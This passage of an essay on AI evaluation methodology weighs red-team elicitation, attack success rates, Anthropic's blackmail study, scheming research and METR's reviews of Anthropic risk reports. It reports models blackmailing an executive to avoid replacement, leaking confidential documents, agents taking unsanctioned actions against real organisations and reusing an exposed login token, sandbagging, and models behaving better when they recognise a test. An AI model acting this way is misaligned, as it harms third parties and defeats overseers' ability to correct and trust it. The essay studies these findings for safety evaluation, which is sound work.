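| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | None |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | None |

The suites are therefore large enough to detect common harms but far too small to detect rare ones. A model that does harm once in a thousand replies would get through StrongREJECT's 313 prompts without a harmful reply 73% of the time. For harms that occur once in 100,000 replies, even the largest suite is about 140 times too small.

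Showing that one model is safer than another takes even more prompts. Suppose a developer cuts the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. It would need to give each model about 3,700 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With the eight suites, that chance ranged from 15% to 59%. A developer could therefore miss a real improvement, or wrongly conclude that two models are equally safe because it found no difference between them.

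Kaur's single scale hides some differences between the suites. XSTest uses 250 harmless prompts to measure whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. Calculating how often these two would catch a harmful reply is therefore rather artificial.

More prompts also won't help if they don't resemble real attacks. Kaur compared two of the suites with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But most real queries are innocent, so attack prompts should look different from them. Researchers would need a large public collection of real attacks to check whether the suites resemble them, and Kaur knows of none.

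Developers could fix some of the reporting at no cost. Kaur looked at nine of their public safety documents and found only one harm figure that came with exact counts of both harmful results and trials. None of the nine reported how strongly the results depended on one another.

### Comparing attack success rates

Red teams often summarise the harm they find as an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that people frequently compare rates that measure different things.

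In their main example, researchers had reported that a new attack method succeeded 89% of the time and an established one 31%. For the new method, they generated 392 responses to each request and had a program pick the most promising one to score, while for the established method they scored a single response. Even if each response had a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 would be harmful 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

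Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much the success rate depends on the way responses are counted. Another team had given an older model 160 plain requests, with no attack method, and reported that 31% succeeded on the first response. The best of the 17 attack methods that team tested succeeded 88% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the same model the same plain requests but counted the best of 50 responses, and 83% succeeded. They used different settings and a slightly different judge, so the figures are not exactly comparable. But much of a sophisticated attack's apparent advantage may come from the number of tries.

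The judge, usually another model that decides whether a response is harmful, can also make equally harmful models appear to differ. Suppose two models each give harmful responses to half of all requests, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. For the first model, it catches 76% of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The reported rate of harmful responses would be 46% for the first model and 60% for the second.

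Some of the "harmful" requests are not harmful. One set included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the set's ten requests about political activities. A high success rate on these requests exaggerates the danger, so the complaint that a red team has overstated its findings is correct here.

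Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that aims only to show that a behaviour can happen, which they call an "existence proof". A well-known experiment of this kind provoked the strongest complaints about too much elicitation.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

In June 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reported what 16 leading models did when they had control of a fictional company's email. In the main scenario, the model learns from the emails that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and plans to replace the model that afternoon. The researchers ran each model 100 times under each condition and counted how often it used the affair to blackmail Kyle.

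| Model | Threat of replacement and conflicting goals | Threat of replacement only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 0% |

In the first condition, the researchers told the model to serve American interests, and the company was moving away from that goal. Nobody told the models to blackmail anyone. In a related scenario, each of the 16 models sometimes leaked confidential documents to a rival company.

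To get these results, the researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They also closed off harmless alternatives by having the emails imply that colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors held the same views. Anthropic said all this in its report and warned that putting so many important clues side by side may have nudged the models into using them. It knew of no such misbehaviour in real use.

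### Ape language and AI scheming

David Sacks, co-chair of the US President's council of science advisers, called the study irresponsible. In Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* (2026), he said that the researchers had revised the prompt more than 200 times to get a headline, that the set-up made blackmail the only logical result, and that a year later nobody had seen such behaviour "in the wild".

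Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) made a more careful version of the complaint in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They work at AISI, so they have no obvious interest in playing down the risks of AI. They compared attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language with research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that people don't want it to have.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Researchers collected such moments but did not count how often the apes produced meaningless combinations. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could use language, recorded every session. When he reviewed the videos, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim with the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a repeated request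 for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues saw similar faults in the research on scheming:

- **Anecdotes.** OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had tried to hire a person online to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and had pretended to be blind. People who retell this often leave out that a researcher suggested the hiring site and did the browsing.
- **Missing controls.** In one study of sandbagging, models did worse on a test after researchers told them to. This could be ordinary obedience.
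- **Menacing cover stories.** A model that has to finish its work but also shut down may waver between the two instructions. It might waver in the same way between two desserts, and nobody would call that a threat to humanity.
- **Contrived scenarios.** The blackmail study shows that models can behave unethically, but not how often they would do so in a less artificial situation.

The first two criticisms mostly don't apply to Anthropic's study. It reports 100 runs per model rather than a few striking transcripts, and its control condition shows that the models didn't blackmail Kyle just because they could. But the control doesn't address the complaint about contrived scenarios, because it removes both the threat and the conflict. A better test of that complaint would keep the threat but let the model contact the chief executive. Anthropic says that models generally preferred ethical ways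 to reach their goals when they had them, so the blackmail rate would probably fall a lot.

### What the contrived set-up can show

Most replies to this complaint concede that the scenario is artificial. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* argues that the purpose was to find out which situations produce dangerous behaviour, not to show how models typically behave. This is a good defence of the experiment, because one genuine case refutes a developer's claim that its model never blackmails anyone, however many revisions the prompt took.

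The number of revisions also weakens the result less than it seems to. The researchers tuned the prompts on only two Claude models, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle as often as Claude Opus 4 did, so the result was not simply a quirk of one model. The researchers may still have found a prompt that would push almost any model towards blackmail, as Sacks alleged.

How often models would blackmail people in real use is a separate matter:

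rate in real use = share of uses that resemble the scenario × rate in the scenario

If one deployment in a million puts a model in Kyle's company, or somewhere very like it, a 96% blackmail rate means about one case per million deployments from such situations. Anthropic measured the 96% rate, but nobody has measured how often deployments put models in those situations. The complaint is therefore sound against anyone who quotes 96% as the rate of blackmail across all deployments.

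The first factor may be larger than it looks. *AIs will be used in unhinged configurations* points out that real deployments also contain strange set-ups, because of common prompting tricks and bugs in scaffolds. A widely used model will encounter some odd situations that no tester thought of. It is therefore unwise to assume that the share is zero, though this argument doesn't establish how large it is.

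The artificial scenario could also have lowered the rate. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before acting. It said the situation was real in 21% of 500 runs, and blackmailed Kyle in 55% of those. It said it was in a test in 65% of the runs, and blackmailed him in 6.5% of those. Anthropic suggests that more realistic scenarios might therefore produce more blackmail.

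That conclusion is uncertain because the researchers did not control which runs ended up in which group, and what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what drives its behaviour. By the same figures, the overall blackmail rate was at most 30%, far below the rates in the table. Adding one paragraph to the prompt apparently changed the rate greatly, which is another reason not to treat any of these rates as a fixed property of the model.

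The claim that nothing similar happens outside a laboratory has become harder to defend. In 2026, UK AISI disclosed that agents in a routine hacking test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. OpenAI describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol, looking for a way into a simulated network, used a login token that another lab's agent had left exposed and opened accounts with outside companies. AISI had not told the agents exactly what they could do on the open internet, which it identified as a possible cause. Sacks could still be right about blackmail, since these incidents began as tests and did not involve it, but the testers had not built a story to provoke this behaviour.

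Summerfield and colleagues also considered the argument that people should accept weaker evidence of scheming because scheming would be catastrophic. They rejected this argument because researchers who let the stakes influence their reading of the evidence will fool themselves. The stakes can still affect how much certainty a regulator demands before a release.

Newer studies address parts of the complaint. *SchemeArena* (2026) varies its test conditions and separately measures whether agents scheme voluntarily and whether they can scheme when given guidance. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond blackmail and describes models sabotaging code and assisting fraud, among other failures. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such a comparison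 can be informative even when the scenario is artificial, because every model faces the same one. However, a model that recognises the test more easily may look safer than it is.

### How researchers ask about side effects

Drug researchers have measured how much patients' answers depend on how they are asked. In *Better ways to question patients about adverse medical events* (2006), Bent, Padula and Avins studied 214 men with enlarged prostates who had all taken a placebo for a month. They randomly assigned each man one of three questionnaires. Two asked an open question about health problems, in different words, and the third listed 53 common side effects.

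| Questionnaire | Problems reported | Men who reported any problem |
|---|---|---|
| First open question | 11 | 14% |
| Second open question | 14 | 13% |
| Checklist | 238 | 77% |

A critic could call the open questions underelicited, because they probably missed many real complaints. A drug company could call the checklist overelicited, because the patients who reported the 238 problems were taking a placebo, so no drug caused them. Both would have a point. Drug trials address this by questioning patients on the drug and on the placebo in the same way and comparing their answers.

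More thorough questioning does not always change the conclusion. *How experiences become data* describes two trials of malaria and HIV drugs in which patients reported more in response to a checklist than to a general question, and more still in long interviews. The extra reports did not change which problems the staff blamed on the drugs. The researchers warned, however, that staff judging one patient at a time can miss an effect that would show up in pooled statistics.

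Trials also differ in how they ask about side effects. *Evaluating harm associated with anti-malarial drugs* surveyed 39 trials and found that 10 used only structured questions about particular symptoms or parts of the body, 7 used only general questions and 12 used both. Comparing raw counts of side effects across these trials would be as misleading as comparing the best of 392 responses with a single one.

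Anthropic's control condition serves as the placebo group. The models in it had the same emails about the affair and the same power to send messages, and none of them blackmailed Kyle. So the 96% is unlike the 238 problems on the checklist, most of which the men would presumably have had anyway. But the control can't show how many deployments will resemble Anthropic's scenario, just as a placebo group can't show how many people outside the trial will take the drug.

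### Making both complaints

It can be consistent to think that the triage study used too little elicitation and the blackmail study used too much. If the triage dispute is about what a chatbot can do and the blackmail dispute is about what models will often do, a person can reasonably ask for more elicitation in the first study and more realism in the second.

The two complaints conflict when they are made about the same kind of claim. If an expert's carefully built prompt can prove that a model is able to triage patients, such a prompt can also prove that a model is able to blackmail. And if only ordinary use counts as evidence about blackmail, a company shouldn't be able to defend its health tool with a success that took 200 revisions of the prompt.

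Safety researchers can make the opposite mistake. It is fair for them to dismiss a clean red-team result as underelicited and accept a single bad transcript, as long as both concern what the model can do. Their mistake is to then use the transcript to predict how often the model will behave that way.

The force of this complaint also depends on who would be doing the eliciting in real life. An attacker who wants help with a weapon may revise a prompt 200 times, so "you tried too hard" is a poor reply to a jailbreak unless the testers worked harder than any likely attacker would. But ordinary companies don't try to make their email software blackmail them, so when testers work hard to elicit blackmail, their effort is a reason to doubt that the behaviour is common.

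A blackmail scenario that rules out every other option may lead a model to blackmail, just as a triage prompt that mentions heart attacks may lead it to the diagnosis. In either case, the person complaining should be able to describe a fairer test and accept its result. This is fairly easy for the blackmail study, because anyone can run UK AISI's *Agentic Misalignment*, a public version of Anthropic's scenarios. A sceptic could rewrite the emails so that the chief executive answers, then count how many models still threaten Kyle.

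## Audits of academic papers and developers' safety reports

Rerunning a test can show that it missed something, but to learn how common such tests are, auditors have to read many reports and compare each one's claims with what the testers did. They have done this for thousands of academic papers and, on a much smaller scale, for AI developers' reports arguing that their models are safe. Because auditors mostly read reports rather than repeat the tests, they can often conclude that a claim lacks support but rarely that it is false.

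### How far behind the tested models were

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work, for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. They found 112,303 candidates and used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts. They kept 18,574 papers that reported a numerical result from testing at least one named model on a practical task in a field such as medicine, law, coding or education.

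For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor took the highest-scoring model tested and subtracted its score from that of the best model publicly available at the time of the test. They used scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch's combined benchmark scale, on which only the differences between scores are meaningful. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

| Papers | Points behind the best model |
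|---|---|
| All 12,668 papers that they could score, when the tests took place | 10.45 (median) |
| The 746 of these that state when the tests took place | 3.52 (median) |
| Papers published around April 2026, compared with the best model that month | 22.46 (average) |

For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 differ by 7.9 points, and four pairs of models one generation apart differ by about 12 points on average.

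The first two figures differ so much because most papers do not give a test date. Only 18.4% of the full texts did. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the day the model came out if that was later. Errors in this assumption could explain the whole difference. Suppose the best available score rises by 14 points a year, and that researchers ran their tests a year before publication. The audit would then compare their models with ones about 7 points stronger than any they could have used. But researchers who record the date may also be more careful to choose a recent model, which would make the dated papers unusually good.

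The papers were behind by either figure. For the lag at the time of testing, 3.52 is the safer figure to quote, although it comes from only about 6% of the papers. Even a gap of that size can matter, since GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are only about 4 points apart and had opposite results on AISI's hardest network.

The lag is larger for someone who reads a new paper as a description of today's AI, because developers release better models while the paper is under review. This larger lag is 22.46 points, a figure that doesn't depend on guessing when the tests took place. It was 7.64 points in April 2023. Gringras and Salahshoor also mention a separate survey of 11,628 publications about language models in medicine, in which Bin Tareaf and colleagues found a growing delay between a model's release and the publication of studies that use it.

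Some of the apparent lag comes from poor labelling. In 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025, the best model tested appeared to be GPT-3.5 or older, but only 174 named GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Most of the others just said "ChatGPT", which the audit treats as a 2023 version of GPT-3.5. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead interpreted "ChatGPT" according to the date, the overall median fell from 10.45 to 9.01.

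The audit also doesn't account for price. In 4,014 papers, researchers tested a model when a stronger one from the same family, released within 90 days of it, was already available. For example, a team might have used GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o. Some of these teams may not have been able to afford the stronger model. Gringras and Salahshoor planned to repeat their analysis with only reasonably cheap models but lacked the historical prices.

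### What the papers leave out

An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%) state their conclusions about "AI" or language models in general rather than about the models tested. The estimate depends on software that classified the abstracts, but the share was almost the same, 53.2%, in a sample of 231 that two people also coded.

Gringras and Salahshoor give an invented example of how such a sentence can mislead. A clinical team tests GPT-4o mini with a bare question, without reasoning, tools or web search, and then writes that language models "fail at clinical diagnosis". A journalist turns this into a headline about AI, and a doctor who reads it cannot tell which system failed.

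Full papers often omit settings too. Of 524 full texts about models that can reason at length before answering, only 111 (21.2%) reported whether reasoning was switched on, compared with 2.2% of abstracts. Readers of the other 413 papers can't tell whether it was on, so they can neither confirm nor rule out underelicitation. Even if reasoning was off, switching it on might not have helped. In the reruns of the Mount Sinai triage cases, both Claude models did slightly better without extended reasoning.

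Gringras and Salahshoor also show how small shortfalls could compound. If a study gets nine settings slightly wrong and each mistake removes 5% of the remaining performance, the model shows 63% of what it could do. If each removes 10%, it shows 39%. This arithmetic assumes that the losses are independent, but Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that settings interact and can compensate for one another. Their worked example, which leaves only 12% of the original performance, also switches to weaker models. It would be a mistake to multiply the score in an actual failure study by eight on this basis.

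### Whether failure studies use worse models

Defenders of AI may suspect that researchers who report a failure chose a weak model to get that result. Gringras and Salahshoor tested a version of this suspicion. Before analysing the data, they publicly registered a prediction that papers with negative conclusions would test models further behind the best one than papers with positive conclusions, after adjusting for field, year and journal. The prediction would count as confirmed only if the difference was statistically significant and kept its direction in at least 90% of 1,000 simulations that allowed for errors in classifying the papers.

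The data did not confirm the prediction, so the audit does not support the charge that failure studies are especially out of date. But it does not prove that the two groups are equal, because guessed dates and misclassified abstracts could hide a real difference. The audit also compares only the choice of model, so it would not detect a difference if failure studies used equally recent models with worse prompts.

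Even a confirmed difference would not have proved bias. Weaker models fail more often, so negative papers would tend to use somewhat older models even if researchers picked their models at random.

The same lag also weakens findings of failure more than findings of success. A newer model will usually pass a test that an older model passed, so the positive finding remains useful, but the newer model may or may not fail a test that the older one failed. A reader can therefore doubt an old failure more than an old success without accusing anyone of bad faith.

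Gringras and Salahshoor reran none of the studies, so their audit gives reason to doubt results without showing that they were wrong. As they write, "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." Some old failures will have disappeared in newer models, but others will have persisted, since newer ChatGPT models were no better overall in Kopka and colleagues' triage test. The audit counts papers that need a rerun, and a paper with a gap of 20 points could also be right about current models.

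### What developers promise to test

The nearest equivalent on the safety side is an audit of the commitments in developers' safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company policy that sets out which catastrophic risks a developer will look for, which test results would concern it, and how it will respond. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

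Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best commitment any rival had made on each criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low marks. Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural in a field with so little practice behind it.

Some of the weakest scores were for defining acceptable risk. Every company scored below 25% on this, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Unless a developer says how much risk it would accept, nobody can work out how hard its testers should try or how high a detection rate its tests need.

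The effort needed to match likely attackers can also change after a model's release. Stelling and colleagues point out that attackers may gain better scaffolds, so a developer may have to strengthen its protections even though the model has not changed. A developer that commits to testing only once, with the methods available before release, would miss these improvements.

These scores measure what companies have written down, not what they do. A developer might test its models thoroughly despite having a vague policy, or ignore a precise one. Stelling and colleagues also score whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. Checking whether a developer's evidence supports a particular safety claim requires reading the argument for that claim.

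### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has several times reviewed reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In 2026 METR's reviewers repeatedly accepted Anthropic's conclusion but criticised the case for it.

| Review | Anthropic's claim | What METR accepted | What METR objected to |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | The risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low | The conclusion, because of other evidence | The report's evidence was inadequate |
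| October | The risk from misaligned models was low as of July | The conclusion, as a best guess | The report could not confidently rule out misalignment |
| November | The risk from automated research was low for the models of July | The conclusion | The models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold |

The May review concerned an inability claim. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by taking over research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because it had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and its questions were badly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

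METR added that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. In its own trial, programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. If Anthropic's respondents overestimated the model in the same way, their doubts about it would be more convincing, but one trial of 16 programmers is weak evidence that they did.

A larger flaw was that Anthropic tried to rule out only the full automation of research. METR thought that a model could contribute to the same danger by greatly speeding up research without fully automating it. Even perfect evidence that Opus 4.6 could not replace researchers would not have ruled out such a speedup.

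METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's original evidence. It agreed because its own tests since the model's release had suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. The absence of such reports is a null result from a large and varied group of users, who together will have tried far more set-ups than one test team could. But a company that had automated its research might not disclose it, and this kind of evidence arrives only after release, too late for the decision that a safety report is supposed to inform.

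Anthropic responded by preparing changes to its report, and METR wrote a second review to account for them. That version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still finds that the report does not adequately support its conclusion.

### When the tests stop giving an upper bound

Newer models have made this kind of claim harder to test. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper bound on what the model could do. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's previous tests, and METR concluded that it could not establish a bound without more hard tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR's reasons included the model's mistakes with subtle instructions, its poor choice of what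 to measure in an open-ended research task, and the trend from earlier models.

Anthropic had the same difficulty. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's next report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, meaning models now score too close to the top for the tests to distinguish between them. A saturated test cannot support a claim that a model lacks an ability, however good the elicitation, because the model no longer fails the test.

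By September, METR was relying mainly on information from the developer. METR (2026) based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 largely on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, along with what it knew of earlier models. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access. An outsider alleging underelicitation would now have to ask how Anthropic had run the benchmarks as well as what METR had done.

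### A case that rests on limited ability

The October review dealt with a different danger, that a model might pursue aims its developer did not intend. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the argument's eight claims. The first is that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Later claims concern how likely the models are to be misaligned and whether safeguards would limit the damage. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

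In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less trust in the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring of the models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

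Whether the methods would have detected a higher risk is a question about their detection rate. METR had raised a similar problem in March. Its main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage was over the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it (METR, 2026).

Because the safeguards are weak, the safety case depends on the models being as limited as they appear, which is the part of the case that underelicitation could most undermine. Strong safeguards would make a mistake about the models' capabilities matter less. The conclusion may also not hold for the next, more capable model, so METR's agreement in October is weak evidence about whether Anthropic would be right to make the same claim in a year's time.

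### What outsiders can see

In November, METR published two documents based on much fuller access. The *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that readers cannot follow all of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

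Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends this approach in general terms. It says that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company gives evaluators deep access and asks them to publish their evidence and conclusions. This is a reasonable answer for instructions that would help someone make a weapon, but it is less satisfying when the missing evidence is the main reason for believing a safety claim. METR partly makes up for the loss with a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which means another expert might have read it differently.

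Academic authors rarely have such a reason for omitting details. A medical team could report the date of its tests, or whether reasoning was on, without revealing anything confidential. *Frontier Lag* cites an audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 medical papers in leading journals, where reporting was better but still incomplete. Nearly all of the papers named the model version, but only 50.9% gave the date and 49.1% the exact prompt.

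Developers sometimes disclose more than academics. Anthropic's August report runs to 186 pages and lists its own limitations. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company also changed an earlier rating of chemical and biological risk for the worse after disclosing that one of the classifiers it uses to screen for dangerous content had had a gap for eleven months. A typical academic paper includes much less about what might have gone wrong. But Gringras and Salahshoor, citing the 2026 AI Index, report that developers' average score on an index of how much they reveal about their models fell from 58 to 40 over two editions.

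### Who does the checking

Academic researchers usually do not make the models they test, which gives them some independence that developers lack. They can still have a stake in the result, such as a publication or a professional interest in showing that AI cannot replace them. Frontier Lag does not settle how much this matters. Gringras and Salahshoor had planned to control for the type of institution where each paper's authors worked when comparing negative and positive papers, but left it out of the final analysis.

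The independence of safety reviewers is more contentious. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to stand aside under the conflict-of-interest standards that apply to financial auditors.

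The terms of the work give this complaint some support. METR did the September assessment without pay, but Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved it. Anthropic also had the right to block the October review entirely. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its comments led to minor edits but did not change their conclusions. Under newer terms, Anthropic gives a METR team employee-like access and cannot veto the team's reports, though it can require redactions. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially.

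METR's public criticism of Anthropic suggests that it is not a captive reviewer. In May it said that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and in October that the company's methods might miss a higher risk. But each time it also endorsed the conclusion that Anthropic needed. We would expect this if the risks really were low, but it could also happen if a friendly reviewer felt free to criticise everything except the result. Another evaluator with the same access and fewer ties to Anthropic could help show which explanation is right.

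### The chance of a rerun

A sceptic can often test an academic failure study by giving the same cases to a newer model, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues did with the triage vignettes. Repeating the original test is harder. If the paper gives no date, exact prompt or model name beyond "ChatGPT", nobody can be sure which system failed or whether better elicitation would have helped it at the time. These details matter less for answering the question most readers care about, which is whether a current model fails too.

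Developers' safety claims are harder to audit than academic papers. The August report covers both released and unreleased models, and outsiders cannot test the unreleased ones. Even the public version of a released model may refuse the dangerous tasks that the claim is about. Much of the case also rests on internal records that outsiders cannot reproduce, such as those on how well the company monitors its own use of the models.

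Outsiders can ask for a second review of the same evidence by people who have not seen the first reviewer's verdict. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is talking to other organisations, so it would have candidate reviewers. But it gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR, and a reviewer who cannot see the redacted evidence would be in much the same position as the public.

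## How much testing effort each kind of claim needs

An auditor who says that someone tested a model too little needs a standard for how much testing would have been enough. Four answers have serious arguments behind them:

- Testers should meet the same standard whichever result they hope for.
- Testers should do more before calling a system safe, because a mistake there costs more.
- Testers should try as hard as the people who will use the model.
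- Testers should never call a model safe only because it failed their tests, however hard they tried.

### The same standard for both conclusions

If ten failures with one prompt are weak evidence that a chatbot can't triage patients, then ten failures with one prompt are equally weak evidence that it can't guide a novice through making a virus, regardless of which result anyone hoped for.

Scott Alexander's blog post *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (Slate Star Codex, 2014) describes what goes wrong when people forget this. An isolated demand for rigor is a strict standard that someone applies only to conclusions they dislike. Alexander imagines a "Science Czar" who reviews research on the minimum wage. When a study finds that a minimum wage helps the economy, the czar asks for a stricter significance level, then for a randomised trial, and then worries that unfavourable trials went unpublished.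 When a study of six restaurants in Ohio finds a nonsignificant trend the other way, the czar declares the debate over. Each of the czar's objections was sound, so people can see the bias only by comparing the two verdicts.

Alexander suggests asking whether people would accept their own argument in other cases. Someone who dismisses the ChatGPT Health study because the tool had to answer with a single letter should be just as wary when a developer cites a multiple-choice biology test as evidence that a model lacks dangerous knowledge. A safety researcher who thinks one attempt per task is too few for a hacking test shouldn't cite a one-attempt study as proof that AI can't do legal work.

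Claims can be held to the same standard without getting the same number of hours of testing. If one procedure reaches a detection rate of 0.9 in an afternoon and another takes six months to reach it, their null results are equally strong evidence. The czar might also have a legitimate reason to set a higher standard for one side, such as believing that a mistake in that direction would hurt more people. That reason is more convincing if the czar gives it before seeing the results.

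### More proof before calling a model safe

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid considering how bad a mistake would be. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on the consequences of being wrong. In his example, we would want much more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

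Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk, and it is a straightforward reason to test harder before making a safety claim. Wrongly reporting that a chatbot can't triage may delay a useful product, while wrongly reporting that a model can't help make a pathogen may contribute to an epidemic. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The AI Security Institute says a key priority is to avoid underestimating abilities that bear on risk.

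The philosopher Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000. Rudner had looked at the moment when a scientist accepts a hypothesis, but Douglas pointed out that scientists also make risky choices earlier, when they set a significance level or interpret an ambiguous observation. One of her cases was research on whether dioxin causes cancer. Pathologists examined liver slides from the same rats in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours, because some slides were borderline. Calling borderline slides cancerous raises the risk of needless regulation, and calling them harmless raises the risk of leaving a real danger unregulated.

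AI testers also face borderline cases. A grader may have to decide whether "see someone today, and go to hospital if your readings are high" counts as sending a patient to hospital, or whether a laboratory protocol with one wrong step counts as dangerous help.

### One rule for the evidence, another for the decision

One can hold everyone to the same standard of evidence and still ask for more evidence before accepting a safety claim. Richard Jeffrey showed how in a 1956 reply to Rudner. He thought scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it, since people use the same hypothesis for different purposes.

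For AI tests, the likelihood formula for null results can do the scientist's part of this, and it contains nothing about hopes or stakes. The stakes come in when someone decides what to do. If p is the probability that a model has a dangerous ability, releasing it has an expected cost of p times the cost of releasing a dangerous model. Withholding it has an expected cost of 1 − p times the cost of withholding a harmless one. Release is the better choice only if

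p / (1 − p) < cost of withholding a harmless model / cost of releasing a dangerous one

The table shows what this requires of a tester who starts at even odds and never gets a false report. The last column assumes independent attempts that each have a 20% chance of revealing the ability.

| Cost of a wrong release, compared with a wrong refusal | Highest acceptable probability of the ability | Detection rate needed | Independent attempts needed |
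|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25% | 67% | 5 |
| 10 times | 9% | 90% | 11 |
| 100 times | 1% | 99% | 21 |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 99.9% | 31 |

Higher stakes call for more testing, but each tenfold rise in the stakes adds only about ten attempts, provided the attempts are independent. If they share a faulty scaffold, the detection rate stops rising long before the testers reach 31 attempts.

The same calculation works for a failure study, but there the worse mistake may be to underestimate the model. Someone who concludes that a chatbot can't triage will keep it from patients, who lose a useful tool if that conclusion is wrong.

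Douglas's argument is a problem for this division, because whoever grades the borderline answers influences the evidence before anyone applies a formula. A tester who counts those answers as safe without saying so has made part of the regulator's decision. Testers can limit this influence by grading the borderline cases both ways. If 10 answers out of 100 are clearly dangerous and 15 are borderline, they can report a range of 10% to 25% and let the regulator decide which end to plan for.

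### The cost of withholding a useful tool

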